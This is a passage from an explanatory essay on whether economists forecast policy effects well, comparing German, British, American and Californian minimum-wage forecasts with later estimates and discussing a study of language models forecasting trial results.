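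Ahrenshop and colleagues told the forecasters about the pilot's null results and let them revise their answers, but they remained too optimistic. Only people who did not claim expertise in the subject adjusted their forecasts as one would expect, while the self-described experts hardly changed theirs. This is close to what Friedman's "spiral of conviction" would predict, though it comes from one trial and one kind of evidence. The forecasters were also off by about 25 percentage points on the simpler questions of what share of people would answer the phone and what share of those would answer the question.

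The choice of trials might exaggerate how much experts overestimate effects. Evans and colleagues found that many researchers collect forecasts after seeing their own results. Researchers who find no effect have more reason to collect them, because a null result is easier to publish if experts expected something else. Measured effects were more tightly bunched around zero in studies where researchers had not registered their plans before seeing the results. Some of the average overestimate could therefore come from the selection of disappointing trials rather than from general optimism among forecasters. Selection can't fully explain gaps as wide as the one in the exercise study. Experts also expected far too much outside nudge research, in a trial of AI coding tools by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

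Experts sometimes get the direction of an effect wrong. For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at institutions in 40 countries and recorded whether anyone contacted the owner. Evans and colleagues use the study as an example, comparing its results with economists' average forecasts.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' average forecast | Actual return rate |
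|---|---|---|
| None | 69 percent | 39 percent |
| About $13 | 69 percent | 57 percent |
| About $94 | 66 percent | 66 percent |

The economists' forecast of the return rate for the fullest wallet was exactly right, but they misjudged the effect of money. They expected it to make no difference or to lower the return rate slightly, but it raised the rate by 27 percentage points. According to the Taipei Times (2019), only 29 percent of the 279 economists surveyed foresaw the outcome. A larger panel would have given much the same average, because most of its members would have shared this cynical view of people who find wallets.

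### How much was predictable all along

When experts forecast a result wrongly, it may have been unpredictable, or they may have made poor use of what they knew. AI forecasts can help distinguish these explanations. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models without web access the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. Vivalt then compared the predictions with results that became public in 2026.

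The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its forecasts differed from the measured effects by a median of 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for a simple benchmark that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Measured effects are imprecise because every trial has a limited number of participants. In the papers where Vivalt could subtract the error this causes, the model's average squared error was less than half the benchmark's.

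These figures mean little if the model had already seen the answers, since language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Vivalt took several precautions:

- She used only papers that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, which for GPT-6 Astra was the end of April 2026.
- She searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, abstracts, CVs and news stories, and dropped the whole paper if any result had come out.
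- She asked the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but did report some for papers she had already excluded, so the check could evidently catch leaks.
- She removed the papers the models had forecast best, up to half the sample, in case those were the leaked ones. The models still beat the benchmark on the rest.

None of this rules out a leak completely. Researchers could also have revised a registered plan after seeing early results, and the plan might then contain hints about them. But a leak large enough to explain the whole advantage looks unlikely.

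The models had no data from the trials they were forecasting, so whatever they got right was predictable from the plans and from what people had already written. Their remaining error is an upper limit on how unpredictable these results were, since a better forecaster might reduce it. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time.

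This weakens one step in the argument from the minimum wage, the commenter's inference that the subject was hard to predict because an expert had difficulty with it. Experts may instead be handling the evidence badly. If so, direct evidence might be more useful than human forecasts suggest, provided something can use it consistently. However, Vivalt did not ask human experts about the same trials, so we can't say how close they would have come to the model's accuracy. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. And many of the effects are close to zero, so an error of 0.053 SD is less impressive than it sounds, and the comparison with the benchmark matters more than the error itself.

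### From a trial to a wage law

The effects of a national minimum wage are harder to forecast than most trial results. Participants in the button-pressing study had ten minutes and one thing to decide, and the academics could read the exact instructions and try the task. Employers facing a higher minimum can respond in many ways over several years, and each employer's best response depends on what its competitors do. A café can raise its prices more safely if the café next door is doing the same. Forecasters don't have to account for this when a trial treats a few hundred people and leaves the rest of the market unchanged.

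Even a well-run trial may be a poor predictor of results elsewhere. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, report that a typical result differs from the average of earlier similar studies by almost 100 percent. Someone forecasting a particular trial knows where it will take place and who will take part, but someone forecasting the effects of a national law has to account for thousands of local labour markets. Some of the differences between those markets should cancel out in the total.

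Governments also don't choose at random which workers a national law will cover, so economists may still disagree about its effect long after the forecasts were due to be scored.

In one respect, though, forecasting the effects of a minimum-wage rise is easier than forecasting trial results, because economists can start from past estimates. Researchers run trials on questions that don't yet have obvious answers, which Bowen suggests may have made the forecasting tasks unusually hard. Many of the scientists who forecast the nudge trials would have done better to start by assuming no effect.

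## Minimum-wage forecasts checked against what happened

Germany introduced its first general minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, on 1 January 2015. Several teams of economists had forecast how many jobs it would eliminate, and other economists later estimated how many it had eliminated. Comparing the forecasts with the later estimates directly tests the premise that experts predict minimum-wage effects badly.

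Knabe, Schöb and Thum (2014) made the best-known forecast in *Der flächendeckende Mindestlohn* ("The nationwide minimum wage"). They predicted a loss of about 910,000 jobs if the labour market was competitive, and about 426,000 if employers had some power to set wages. A team at IZA, a labour research institute in Bonn, predicted that employers would cut 570,000 jobs.

Other forecasters were less alarmed. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, expected the law to reduce the number of new jobs in 2015 by about 140,000, according to *Short-Term Macroeconomic Evaluation of the German Minimum Wage with a VAR/VECM* (Herzog-Stein and Logeay, 2019). The research institutes that publish a joint forecast for the German economy expected 260,000 fewer minijobs but 77,000 more regular jobs, a net loss of 183,000. Minijobs paid at most €450 a month and carried reduced social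 insurance contributions.

### The arithmetic of a job-loss forecast

A forecast like 910,000 depends on how many people earn less than the new minimum, how far each one's pay must rise, and how sharply employers cut jobs when pay rises. Knabe and colleagues estimated the first two from a household survey, projecting its wages forward to 2015. They concluded that about 5 million people, or 14 percent of employees, would earn less than €8.50 without the new minimum. To estimate how sharply employers would cut jobs, they assumed an own-wage elasticity of −0.75.

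For a small rise, one can simply multiply. A worker on €7.50 needs a rise of 13.3 percent, and 0.75 times that is a job loss of 10 percent. For a large rise, multiplying gives too big an answer, so Knabe and colleagues used a curve:

share of jobs lost = 1 − (old wage ÷ minimum wage)^0.75

The formula gives a job loss of 9.0 percent at a wage of €7.50 and 32.8 percent at €5.00. The forecaster applies it to each wage group and adds up the jobs lost.

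Suppose a town has 1,000 workers on €5.00 and 1,000 on €7.50. The table shows the forecast for different elasticities, each replacing 0.75 in the exponent.

| Assumed elasticity | Jobs lost at €5.00 | Jobs lost at €7.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 328 | 90 | 418 |
| −0.3 | 147 | 37 | 184 |
| −0.1 | 52 | 12 | 64 |

Every row uses the same workers and wages, but the largest forecast is more than six times the smallest. Any elasticity below zero produces a forecast of job losses, so a forecaster who uses this method has decided the direction of the effect before looking at the wage data.

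The lower figure of 426,000 allows for monopsony. Knabe and colleagues assumed that the least productive worker an employer hires brings in 20 percent more than they earn. Employers can then afford a modest rise, and some hire more people, as the café did in the earlier example. Employment of workers on €7.50 grows by 4.4 percent, but employment of those on €5.00 still falls by 23 percent.

Knabe and colleagues urged caution about the total because about 660,000 of the 910,000 predicted losses were marginal jobs, many held by students and pensioners. They expected only 160,000 full-time jobs to be lost.

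### What happened to German jobs

Employment kept growing after the law took effect, by 1.4 to 1.9 percent a year up to April 2017. Minijobs were the exception, with 153,000 fewer in April 2015 than a year earlier. About half the people who left minijobs moved into regular employment, while the rest stopped working or registered as unemployed.

These figures come from *Beschäftigungseffekte des gesetzlichen Mindestlohns* ("Employment effects of the statutory minimum wage"), in which Bruttel, Baumann and Dütsch (2019) compared the forecasts with later studies. All three worked for the office that supports Germany's Minimum Wage Commission, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

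The law covered the whole country, so researchers had no unaffected region for comparison. Most instead compared places where many people had earned less than €8.50 with places where few had. The studies consistently found that the minimum wage reduced the number of minijobs, typically by 1 to 3 percent. For regular jobs, some found a small gain, some a small loss and some no clear effect. Most found a slight fall in total employment.

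Only a few researchers converted their results into numbers of jobs. Caliendo and co-authors estimated a loss of 140,000. Bossler and Gerner compared firms that had paid someone less than €8.50 with firms that had not, and estimated a loss of up to 60,000, mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Pusch and Heise (2020), in *The minimum wage in Germany five years on*, calculated a loss of about 27,000.

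In VoxEU's *Reallocation effects of the minimum wage*, Dustmann and co-authors report no fall in employment. They followed individual workers and found that those who had earned less than €8.50 were slightly more likely to be in work two years later than similar workers had been before the reform. This comparison starts with people who already have jobs, so it would miss the slower hiring that Bossler and Gerner found. But Dustmann and co-authors also compared employment across 401 districts, which should pick up slower hiring, and found no effect. Low-paid workers tended to move to larger and more productive employers, often with a longer commute, and some firms with fewer than three employees closed.

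The table gives the absolute error of each forecast, in thousands of jobs, under three assumptions about the true loss.

| Forecast | Predicted loss | Error if 140 were lost | Error if 60 were lost | Error if none were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knabe and colleagues, competitive market | 910 | 770 | 850 | 910 |
| IZA team | 570 | 430 | 510 | 570 |
| Knabe and colleagues, monopsony | 426 | 286 | 366 | 426 |
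| Joint forecast | 183 | 43 | 123 | 183 |
| Council of Economic Experts | 140 | 0 | 80 | 140 |

The Council's perfect score in one column is partly luck, because it depends on which estimate one accepts. But the ranking is the same in every column, and the gap between the top three rows and the bottom two is far too wide for disputes over method to explain.

Averaging the forecasts would have helped only a little, because every team overestimated the loss or, at best, was exactly right. The midpoint of Knabe and colleagues' two figures, averaged with the other three forecasts, gives about 390,000, nearly three times the largest estimate of the true loss.

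The range of job losses forecast by Knabe and colleagues, 426,000 to 910,000, is misleading as a measure of uncertainty because it shows only how two versions of one model differ. Both versions used the same elasticity and the same wage data, and the true loss was almost certainly below 426,000.

### Cuts in hours

A count of jobs leaves out work lost through shorter hours. Bonin and co-authors found that the minimum wage reduced the contractual hours of low-paid workers in regular jobs by about 5 percent, or 1.5 hours a week, which they calculated was equivalent to about 79,000 full-time jobs. However, the hours these workers said they actually worked did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Some may have worked unpaid overtime, which would get round the law, and others may have misreported their hours. Caliendo and co-authors found that both contractual and actual hours fell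 by a little over 3 percent.

Shorter hours also offset much of the rise in hourly pay. Between 2014 and 2016, low-paid workers' average hourly wage rose by 14 percent, but their monthly wage rose by only 4 percent.

Adding the cuts in hours, equal to 79,000 full-time jobs, to the highest estimate of jobs lost gives about 220,000. This total mixes different kinds of job and probably overstates the damage, but it is only about half of Knabe and colleagues' lower figure. Counting the cuts in hours therefore makes the joint forecast look more accurate, but the larger forecasts are still too high.

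### The forecasters' defence

Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute in Munich, defended economists' warnings two years after Germany's minimum-wage law took effect. He points out in *The Minimum Wage* that rising employment does not prove that the law eliminated no jobs. He is right, and Germany's jobs boom therefore does not prove the forecasts wrong, because employment might have risen more without the law.

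The causal studies do estimate the counterfactual, but they support only a weak version of the defence. Fuest cites a comparison of firms that implies about 60,000 fewer new jobs in 2015, and acknowledges that employment grew no more slowly in the regions the law affected most. Both results may be right, because if workers who would have joined an affected firm found jobs at another firm nearby, the loss would appear in a comparison of firms but not in a comparison of regions. Dustmann and co-authors' finding that workers moved to better employers is consistent with this explanation. Either way, Fuest was right that the loss was probably above zero, but the estimate of 60,000 is far below the forecast of 910,000.

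Comparisons between regions can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere, so Herzog-Stein and Logeay studied the whole economy. They fitted a statistical model to data from 1991 to 2014 and used it to forecast what would have happened from 2015 without a minimum wage. Actual employment was higher than the forecast, though how much higher depended on the details of the model. This method also attributes the effects of anything else that changed in 2015 to the minimum wage. The result is therefore poor evidence that the law created jobs, but it gives no sign of a large nationwide job loss that the regional studies missed.

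Another defence is that the strong economy hid the damage. Bruttel and colleagues reply that the forecasting models did not account for the state of the economy, so the forecasters can't appeal to it afterwards. The boom probably made it easier for firms to raise prices instead of cutting jobs, and a recession might have produced a different result.

Incomplete enforcement is a better excuse for the forecasters. In 2016, between 750,000 and 1.8 million people still earned less than €8.50, depending on the survey. Employers had paid between 47 and 80 percent of the extra wages that full compliance would have required. Even if we scale the main forecast down to 47 percent of its original size, the predicted loss is still about 430,000 jobs.

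The forecasters' best defence is that the job losses may come later. Some economists argue that a minimum wage has small effects at first and larger ones later, as firms replace old equipment with machines that need fewer workers. Most of the studies cover only 2015 and 2016. Bruttel and colleagues found no clear sign that job growth was slowing, but they leave the long-run question open. The Council and the joint forecast gave figures for 2015, so their forecasts are easy to check. Knabe and colleagues gave no date by which the jobs would be gone, so there is no exact point at which their forecast failed.

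### Which assumptions failed

The largest mistake was probably the elasticity. Knabe and colleagues used −0.75, but with their own wage data, a loss of 140,000 jobs would correspond to roughly −0.1.

Part of the error came from the wage data. Knabe and colleagues expected about 1.1 million people to earn less than €5 an hour in 2015. Official figures from a survey of employers, published in 2016, put the number at 430,000. The difference matters because the formula predicts the heaviest losses among the lowest-paid. If a third of the jobs below €5 disappear, 1.1 million such workers account for more than 360,000 of the 910,000 predicted losses. Nearly 300,000 people in minijobs appeared to earn less than €3 an hour, and Knabe and colleagues assigned them all a wage of €2.75. The formula predicts that more than half of those jobs, roughly 160,000, would disappear. Knabe and colleagues noted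 that including this group would tend to exaggerate the losses.

If pay had to rise by less than the forecasters thought, the outcome implies an elasticity further from zero than −0.1. So we can't say exactly how much of the error came from each mistake.

The forecasts also left out most of what employers did instead of cutting jobs. In the German forecasters' model, employers could adjust only employment. Between 2014 and 2016, taxi fares rose by 15.2 percent and restaurant and café prices by 5 percent, while consumer prices overall rose by 0.8 percent. From 2014 to 2015, profits in affected firms fell by about 9 percentage points relative to other firms. Wilkinson had complained of not knowing in advance which of these would adjust.

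Some critics blame the competitive model. Herzog-Stein, Kromphardt and Logeay (2022), in *Fehlprognosen und Fehlurteile* ("Wrong forecasts and misjudgements"), compared two reports that the Minimum Wage Commission had ordered after the law took effect. Both teams had to start from the same wage increases. One used equilibrium models in the competitive tradition and got job losses that Herzog-Stein and colleagues call completely unrealistic. The other used a Keynesian model, in which higher wages also raise spending, and got small job gains or losses. All three critics disclose that they helped write the Keynesian report. They also found that adding realistic frictions to the competitive model did not help if its other parameters stayed the same, which suggests that the parameter values mattered at least as much as the theory.

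### Britain in 1999

Britain's national minimum wage began in April 1999 at £3.60 an hour. Business groups had opposed it, and opponents had warned of two million unemployed, but nothing like that happened. By 2014 even Knabe and colleagues accepted that researchers largely agreed it had caused hardly any significant job losses, though it had led to some reduction in hours and somewhat worse prospects for young workers about to qualify for a higher rate.

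The two million figure came from a political campaign, and it is unfair to count it as an economists' forecast unless someone can trace it to a calculation with a stated wage and elasticity. Bosch (2010), in *Beschäftigung und Mindestlöhne* ("Employment and minimum wages"), recalls that most economists in the mid-1990s did assume that minimum wages reduce employment. That assumption predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and the British evidence counts against it.

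The British minimum was also fairly modest. Only about 5 percent of employees had earned less than £3.60, and raising their pay to that level took an average increase of 10.9 percent, some of which they would have received anyway as wages grew.

### American forecasts that nobody can score

American economists have made many predictions about federal minimum-wage rises that Congress has not passed. The University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center asked a panel of leading economists whether a $9 federal minimum would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Of the panel, 34 percent agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain. Weighting the answers by each economist's confidence barely changed the result.

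The panel favoured the policy much more than this split suggests. When the centre asked whether the costs were small enough to make a $9 minimum desirable, 47 percent agreed and 11 percent disagreed. Some economists evidently thought the policy was worthwhile even if it eliminated a few jobs.

Even if Congress had passed the $9 minimum, the first question would have been hard to score, because nobody defined "noticeably". David Cutler of Harvard said the word made him pause. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small negative effect, which could count as either answer.

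The Kent A. Clark Center later asked its panel whether a $15 minimum by 2020 would leave employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower". Several panellists said they had little evidence to base an answer on. Eric Maskin doubted that earlier studies revealed much about such a big increase, and Larry Samuelson explained that estimated elasticities describe only what happens near existing wages. Unusually, William Nordhaus gave a number, a fall of perhaps 1 or 2 percent. When the center asked European economists a similar question, Hans-Joachim Voth said that employment must fall at some point but that nobody knows where that point is.

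These economists were more cautious than the German forecasters, and their caution was justified. They knew that researchers had studied modest rises but not one this large. The German minimum posed the same problem, because it affected a much larger share of workers than Britain's had.

The Congressional Budget Office, unlike the panels, has to supply numbers. In *The Effects of a Minimum-Wage Increase on Employment and Family Income* (2014), it estimated that a federal minimum of $10.10 would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the true effect would lie between a very slight loss and a loss of 1 million. For a $9 minimum, its central estimate was a loss of 100,000, with a likely range from a very slight gain to a loss of 200,000. Congress enacted neither, nor the later proposals for $15 and $17, so the office's forecasts for them can't be compared with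 outcomes. Researchers can use state and city minimum-wage rises to test the elasticities behind the forecasts, but that would test only one input, not the office's record.

### Too little evidence or too little use of it

The errors in Germany came from gaps in both the wage data and the evidence on a minimum wage's effects. The forecasters could not have used the 2016 employer survey to find out how many people earned less than €5. They had the earlier version of that survey, but it left out firms with fewer than ten employees, where low pay is common, so they had good reason to prefer household data. Germany had also never had a national minimum wage, so nobody had evidence on its long-run effects there.

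The forecasters had more evidence on the elasticity than they used. Knabe and colleagues discussed the British and American studies at length but set them aside because Germany's minimum would reach further up the wage scale. They calculated that a German minimum affecting the same 5 percent of workers as Britain's would have been only €6.22. This is a serious objection to copying the British result. Bruttel and colleagues answer that Germany was not unusual by another common measure, since €8.50 was 48 percent of the median full-time wage, about the same as in Britain or the Netherlands. In eastern Germany, however, it was sometimes more than 60 percent.

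The forecasters took their elasticity from general studies of how employers respond to wages, which put it between −0.6 and −2 for low-paid work in Germany. None of those studies covered a national minimum wage. If evidence from other countries' minimum wages was too remote to use, it is hard to see why these studies were better.

Bruttel and colleagues overstate their case when they compare −0.75 with reviews of minimum-wage studies that found elasticities between −0.01 and −0.12. Most of those figures are for a 1 percent rise in the legal minimum, not in workers' average pay, so the own-wage elasticities would be further from zero. Knabe and colleagues had explained this difference in a footnote, which also cites a well-known American study whose traditional method gave an own-wage elasticity of −0.787, very close to their own assumption. The footnote adds that the study's preferred method,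 comparing neighbouring counties, gave a much smaller effect. Knabe and colleagues knew about this smaller estimate but did not run their model with it.

They could also have learned more from Germany itself. Several industries already had their own minimum wages, and in 2011 research institutes evaluated eight of them for the government. Most of the evaluations found no significant job losses, though some found signs of losses in eastern Germany, and several relied on weak data. In 2010, Bosch had complained that German economists were systematically ignoring the new research from Britain and the United States.

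The outcome did not end the disagreement. When the government decided to raise the minimum to €12, Knabe, Schöb and Thum contributed to a forum with Gürtzgen, Fedorets and colleagues, under a title stating that the social risks remained. Because €12 was a much higher minimum, a forecaster could be wrong about the first one and still have reason to worry about this one, though Friedman might see the spiral of conviction here.

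### Whether the famous failures are typical

The forecast of 900,000 lost jobs became famous because it was the most alarming, and is still well known because it was so wrong. According to Bruttel and colleagues, the media gave it more attention than any other version of the forecast. Bruttel, Baumann and Himmelreicher (2017) write that expert assessments before the reform differed widely and that some experts had warned against exaggerating the losses. Peter Bofinger, a member of the Council of Economic Experts, considered €8.50 defensible.

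The number the Council published was among the most accurate forecasts. It is easy to misremember as another failed forecast because the Council warned of "clearly negative employment effects".

A survey from the 1990s suggests that ordinary specialists can do quite well. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, asked labour economists at leading American universities to estimate how a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage would affect teenage employment. The median estimate was a 1 percent reduction. The mean was about twice as large, because a minority expected much bigger losses. Bruttel and colleagues cite a later review of studies published between 2001 and 2013, which found typical reductions of 0.7 to 1.2 percent for a rise of that size. The median estimate falls within that range, but the comparison is rough, since not all of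 those studies concern teenagers, and the economists were partly summarising research they had already read.

Still, some economists repeatedly overestimated job losses in Germany, while others working at the same time, with access to the same published research, came close. Forecasts from 2007 to 2009 had predicted losses of up to 1.2 million jobs from a minimum of only €7.50, and Herzog-Stein and colleagues describe similar failed warnings from before the government made it easier to set minimum wages by industry. Nobody has collected all the forecasts made before minimum-wage rises, so we can't calculate how often economists get them badly wrong.

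The size of the errors also depends on what we compare them with. The forecast of 910,000 lost jobs was a very poor guide to what would happen to the 5 million people on low pay, but as a forecast of total employment it was off by between 2 and 3 percent.

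## What studies of minimum-wage rises have settled

The largest German forecasts were far off by almost any estimate of the actual job losses. A forecast that misses by a percentage point or two is harder to judge, because the economists who measure the effects of minimum-wage rises disagree with each other by about that much, mostly over what would have happened without the rise.

### Choosing a comparison

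In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 an hour to $5.05, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not raise its own. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before the rise and again late in the year. On average, restaurants in New Jersey gained about 0.6 full-time jobs, counting two part-time jobs as one, while those in eastern Pennsylvania lost about 2.2. If employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the higher minimum added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant.

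Most of that gain comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. The result therefore depends on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would have had a similar decline without the rise, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether two places followed similar trends before a rise, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

Dube's lecture slides, *US Minimum Wages*, contrast this local comparison with a national one that David Neumark and William Wascher published in 1992. They followed states over several years and found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 3 percent. They later criticised Card and Krueger's study, and Card and Krueger replied with administrative records, which again showed no job loss.

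Arindrajit Dube and Neumark have disagreed for much of the time since. In 2010, Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich extended the border comparison to neighbouring counties across the United States and found no relationship between minimum wages and restaurant jobs. *What's Across the Border?* (Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2023) used commuting zones that straddle state lines instead of pairs of counties, and found job losses. Dube, Reich and colleagues answered that the zones were already following different trends in the 1990s, and that the same method shows no substantial loss with data from after 2000. Comparisons of neighbouring areas can thus give different answers depending on how researchers define a neighbour and which years they include.

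### One set of rises, two readings

Cengiz and colleagues, a team that includes Dube, studied how minimum-wage rises change the number of jobs at each wage. Suppose a state raises its minimum from $9 to $10. Jobs that paid $9.50 will now pay $10 or a little more if employers keep the workers, and will disappear if they don't. The team counted the jobs missing from the $4 below each new minimum and the extra jobs in the $5 above it. Across 138 state rises, the two numbers were almost identical, at about 1.7 percent of total employment each.

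Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalysed the same rises with the same team's data. They accepted the basic method, which compares each rise with states that made no change of their own in the surrounding years. Older regressions pooled all states and years, and could use a state that had just raised its minimum as the comparison for another. After reproducing the original result, they changed several other choices. The table shows the estimated effect on all jobs in the state, averaged over the five years after a rise.

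| How they measured jobs | Larger states count for more | Every state counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs divided by current population | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Jobs divided by a fixed population | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Fixed population, overlapping rises merged | −0.9% | −1.5% |

The top row is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the other estimates are significantly negative.

The choice of population matters because some states lost people, relative to others, after raising their minimum wage. If a state with 1,000,000 adults and 600,000 jobs loses 10,000 adults and 6,000 jobs, 60 percent of adults still have a job and the measured effect is zero. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) points out that the estimate should include the lost jobs if the higher minimum drove people away, but that dividing by current population correctly removes those jobs if people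 left for an unrelated reason, such as expensive housing. Nobody has shown why people left the states that raised their minimum.

A more technical problem is that 58 of the 138 rises came less than five years after another one in the same state, so their "before" periods include the aftermath of the earlier rises. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez kept only the first rise in each cluster, leaving 80, the estimated losses grew.

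Counting every state equally roughly doubles the estimated loss, because California and New York seem to have suffered less than smaller states. Forecasts of a national law's effect should probably give large states more weight, since most workers live there, but equal weights might work better for forecasting the effect of the next rise in Idaho.

In one of the larger estimates, the version with a fixed population and equal weights, almost two thirds of the lost jobs had paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez suggest that a higher minimum closes some businesses, which would eliminate managers' jobs as well as cashiers'. Still, it would be strange for most of the job losses to be among jobs that already paid more than the new minimum. Perhaps these states' economies were already weakening for other reasons. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan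 Roth thinks earlier trends may be a bigger problem than they appear in the paper's charts.

The results for restaurants are harder to dismiss. All 18 of the main estimates are significantly negative, with losses between 0.9 and 2.0 percent, including those that divide by current population, as Cengiz and colleagues did. City Journal interprets the results to mean that restaurant workers as a group probably lost more from the missing jobs than they gained in pay.

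Some of the disagreement is within the margin of error. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote two own-wage elasticities for restaurants from a handbook chapter by Dube and Attila Lindner. An older kind of regression gives −0.52 (95 percent confidence interval about −1.2 to +0.2), and the newer method gives −0.03 (about −0.3 to +0.3). An elasticity of −0.2 is within both ranges.

### The typical estimate

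Dube and Zipperer found a median own-wage elasticity of −0.13 in the 72 studies published in academic journals. At that elasticity, low-paid workers as a group keep about 87 percent of the extra earnings they would have had if no jobs had disappeared. The mean was further from zero, at −0.25, because a minority of studies found large job losses. In 71 percent of the studies, the elasticity was closer to zero than −0.4, which Dube and Zipperer call a small effect. The German forecasters assumed −0.75, near the more negative end of the range that Dube and Zipperer call medium.

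The median was 0.02 in the 21 published studies of low-wage workers in general, rather than of teenagers or restaurant staff. One possible reason is that some employers replace teenagers with older workers, which would appear as job losses in a study of teenagers alone.

A review that counts only the direction of each result can give a much gloomier impression without contradicting these findings, because a median of −0.13 means that most studies found some job loss. Reviews can also mislead by mixing own-wage elasticities with responses to the legal minimum. Dube and Zipperer mention one that lists an own-wage elasticity of −0.14, which is a small effect, beside a figure of −0.07 for the response of total employment to the legal minimum. The second figure implies very large job losses among the few workers who earn the minimum.

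Published estimates may also be an unrepresentative sample. Even if minimum wages had no effect on jobs, a few small, imprecise studies would find large losses by chance. If journals preferred clear results, they would publish those studies and not the rest. In 2009, the economists Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley looked for this pattern in nearly 1,500 estimates from 64 American studies. The imprecise estimates were heavily skewed towards job losses, while the most precise ones clustered near zero. After correcting for selective publication, Doucouliagos and Stanley found little or no effect on jobs.

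The bias could now run the other way. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez accuse the newer studies of mainly reporting the versions of their analysis that find no harm. Researchers can guard against bias in either direction by choosing their method before seeing the data. Few do, but Jeffrey Clemens and Michael Strain did so for part of their work. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes on Hours* (2026) follows their plan with American data from 2011 to 2019. It finds that larger rises reduced the working week of people with little education and experience by just under an hour, while smaller rises had no detectable effect.

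### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide from $16 an hour to $20. A commentary in CalMatters (2024) criticized headlines that predicted mass layoffs and even the end of fast food in the state. Several teams then measured the effects, often using the same data.

Pay rose by much less than the 25 percent increase in the legal minimum. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*, explains that many chains already paid more than $16. The burger chain In-N-Out, for example, offered new staff $17.50 in 2023, and some cities had their own higher minimums.

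| Estimate | Pay | Jobs | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich's team | +11% | No loss | Not negative |
| Clemens's team, after one year | +8% | −1.5% or −3%, depending on the data | −0.19 or −0.38 |
| Clemens's team, after two years | +8% | About −3.5% | −0.44 |
| Dube, simple comparison | +7.5% | −1.4% | −0.19 |
| Dube, reweighted comparison | About +7% | −0.3% | −0.04 |

The job figures for Clemens's team come from *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), which they have since revised. The elasticities are those figures divided by the 8 percent rise in pay that Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) reports from the team's work. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) tried 32 versions of the analysis, with elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26.

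Clemens's team and Dube both used two government data sets, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), so most of the gap between their estimates must come from how they used the data. One difference is the comparison group. In the first version of their paper, *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, Clemens, Edwards and Meer compared fast-food employment in California with that in the rest of the country and found that it fell by 2.7 percent, or 3.2 percent after adjusting for earlier trends. Dube compared California only with the 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 still applies to fast food.

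Dube then reweighted those states so that their combined employment matched California's path before the law, which reduced the estimated loss from 1.4 percent to 0.3 percent. According to Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of the paper, Idaho received 61 percent of the weight and Utah 22 percent. The method favors states whose fast-food employment had moved like California's, even if they differ from California in other ways, as Idaho does. The comparison works as long as nothing besides the law makes employment in California and the weighted states diverge afterwards.

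The two data sets also count workers differently. The QCEW includes everyone on the payroll during the pay period that contains the 12th of the month. If a cashier quits and a replacement starts within that period, the QCEW counts two workers for one job. Dube found that far fewer people left their jobs after the rise. Fewer departures mean less double counting, so the headcount falls even if every job survives. This may help explain why, after one year, Clemens's team found a loss twice as large in the QCEW as in the QWI.

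It doesn't explain the second year, when the team found a loss of about 3.5 percent in both. Dube's QWI data stopped at the end of 2024, so part of the disagreement may be about how long to wait. But the longer researchers wait, the more other events interfere. Reich told Rogelberg that future studies will have to allow for immigration raids. Private employment in California fell by 3.1 percent after the raids, according to researchers at the University of California, Merced.

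Reich's team at Berkeley avoided the government data and counted workers from the locations of their phones, assuming, as Capital & Main explains, that anyone who stayed in a restaurant for more than four hours worked there. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can’t Wait*, used the same rule and found that staffing at the affected restaurants fell by 8 percent. Pandit compared these restaurants with full-service restaurants and shops in California counties without local wage laws, which could exaggerate the loss. If the affected restaurants lost 2 percent of their staff and the other businesses gained 2 percent because customers switched to them, the measured fall would be 4 percent.

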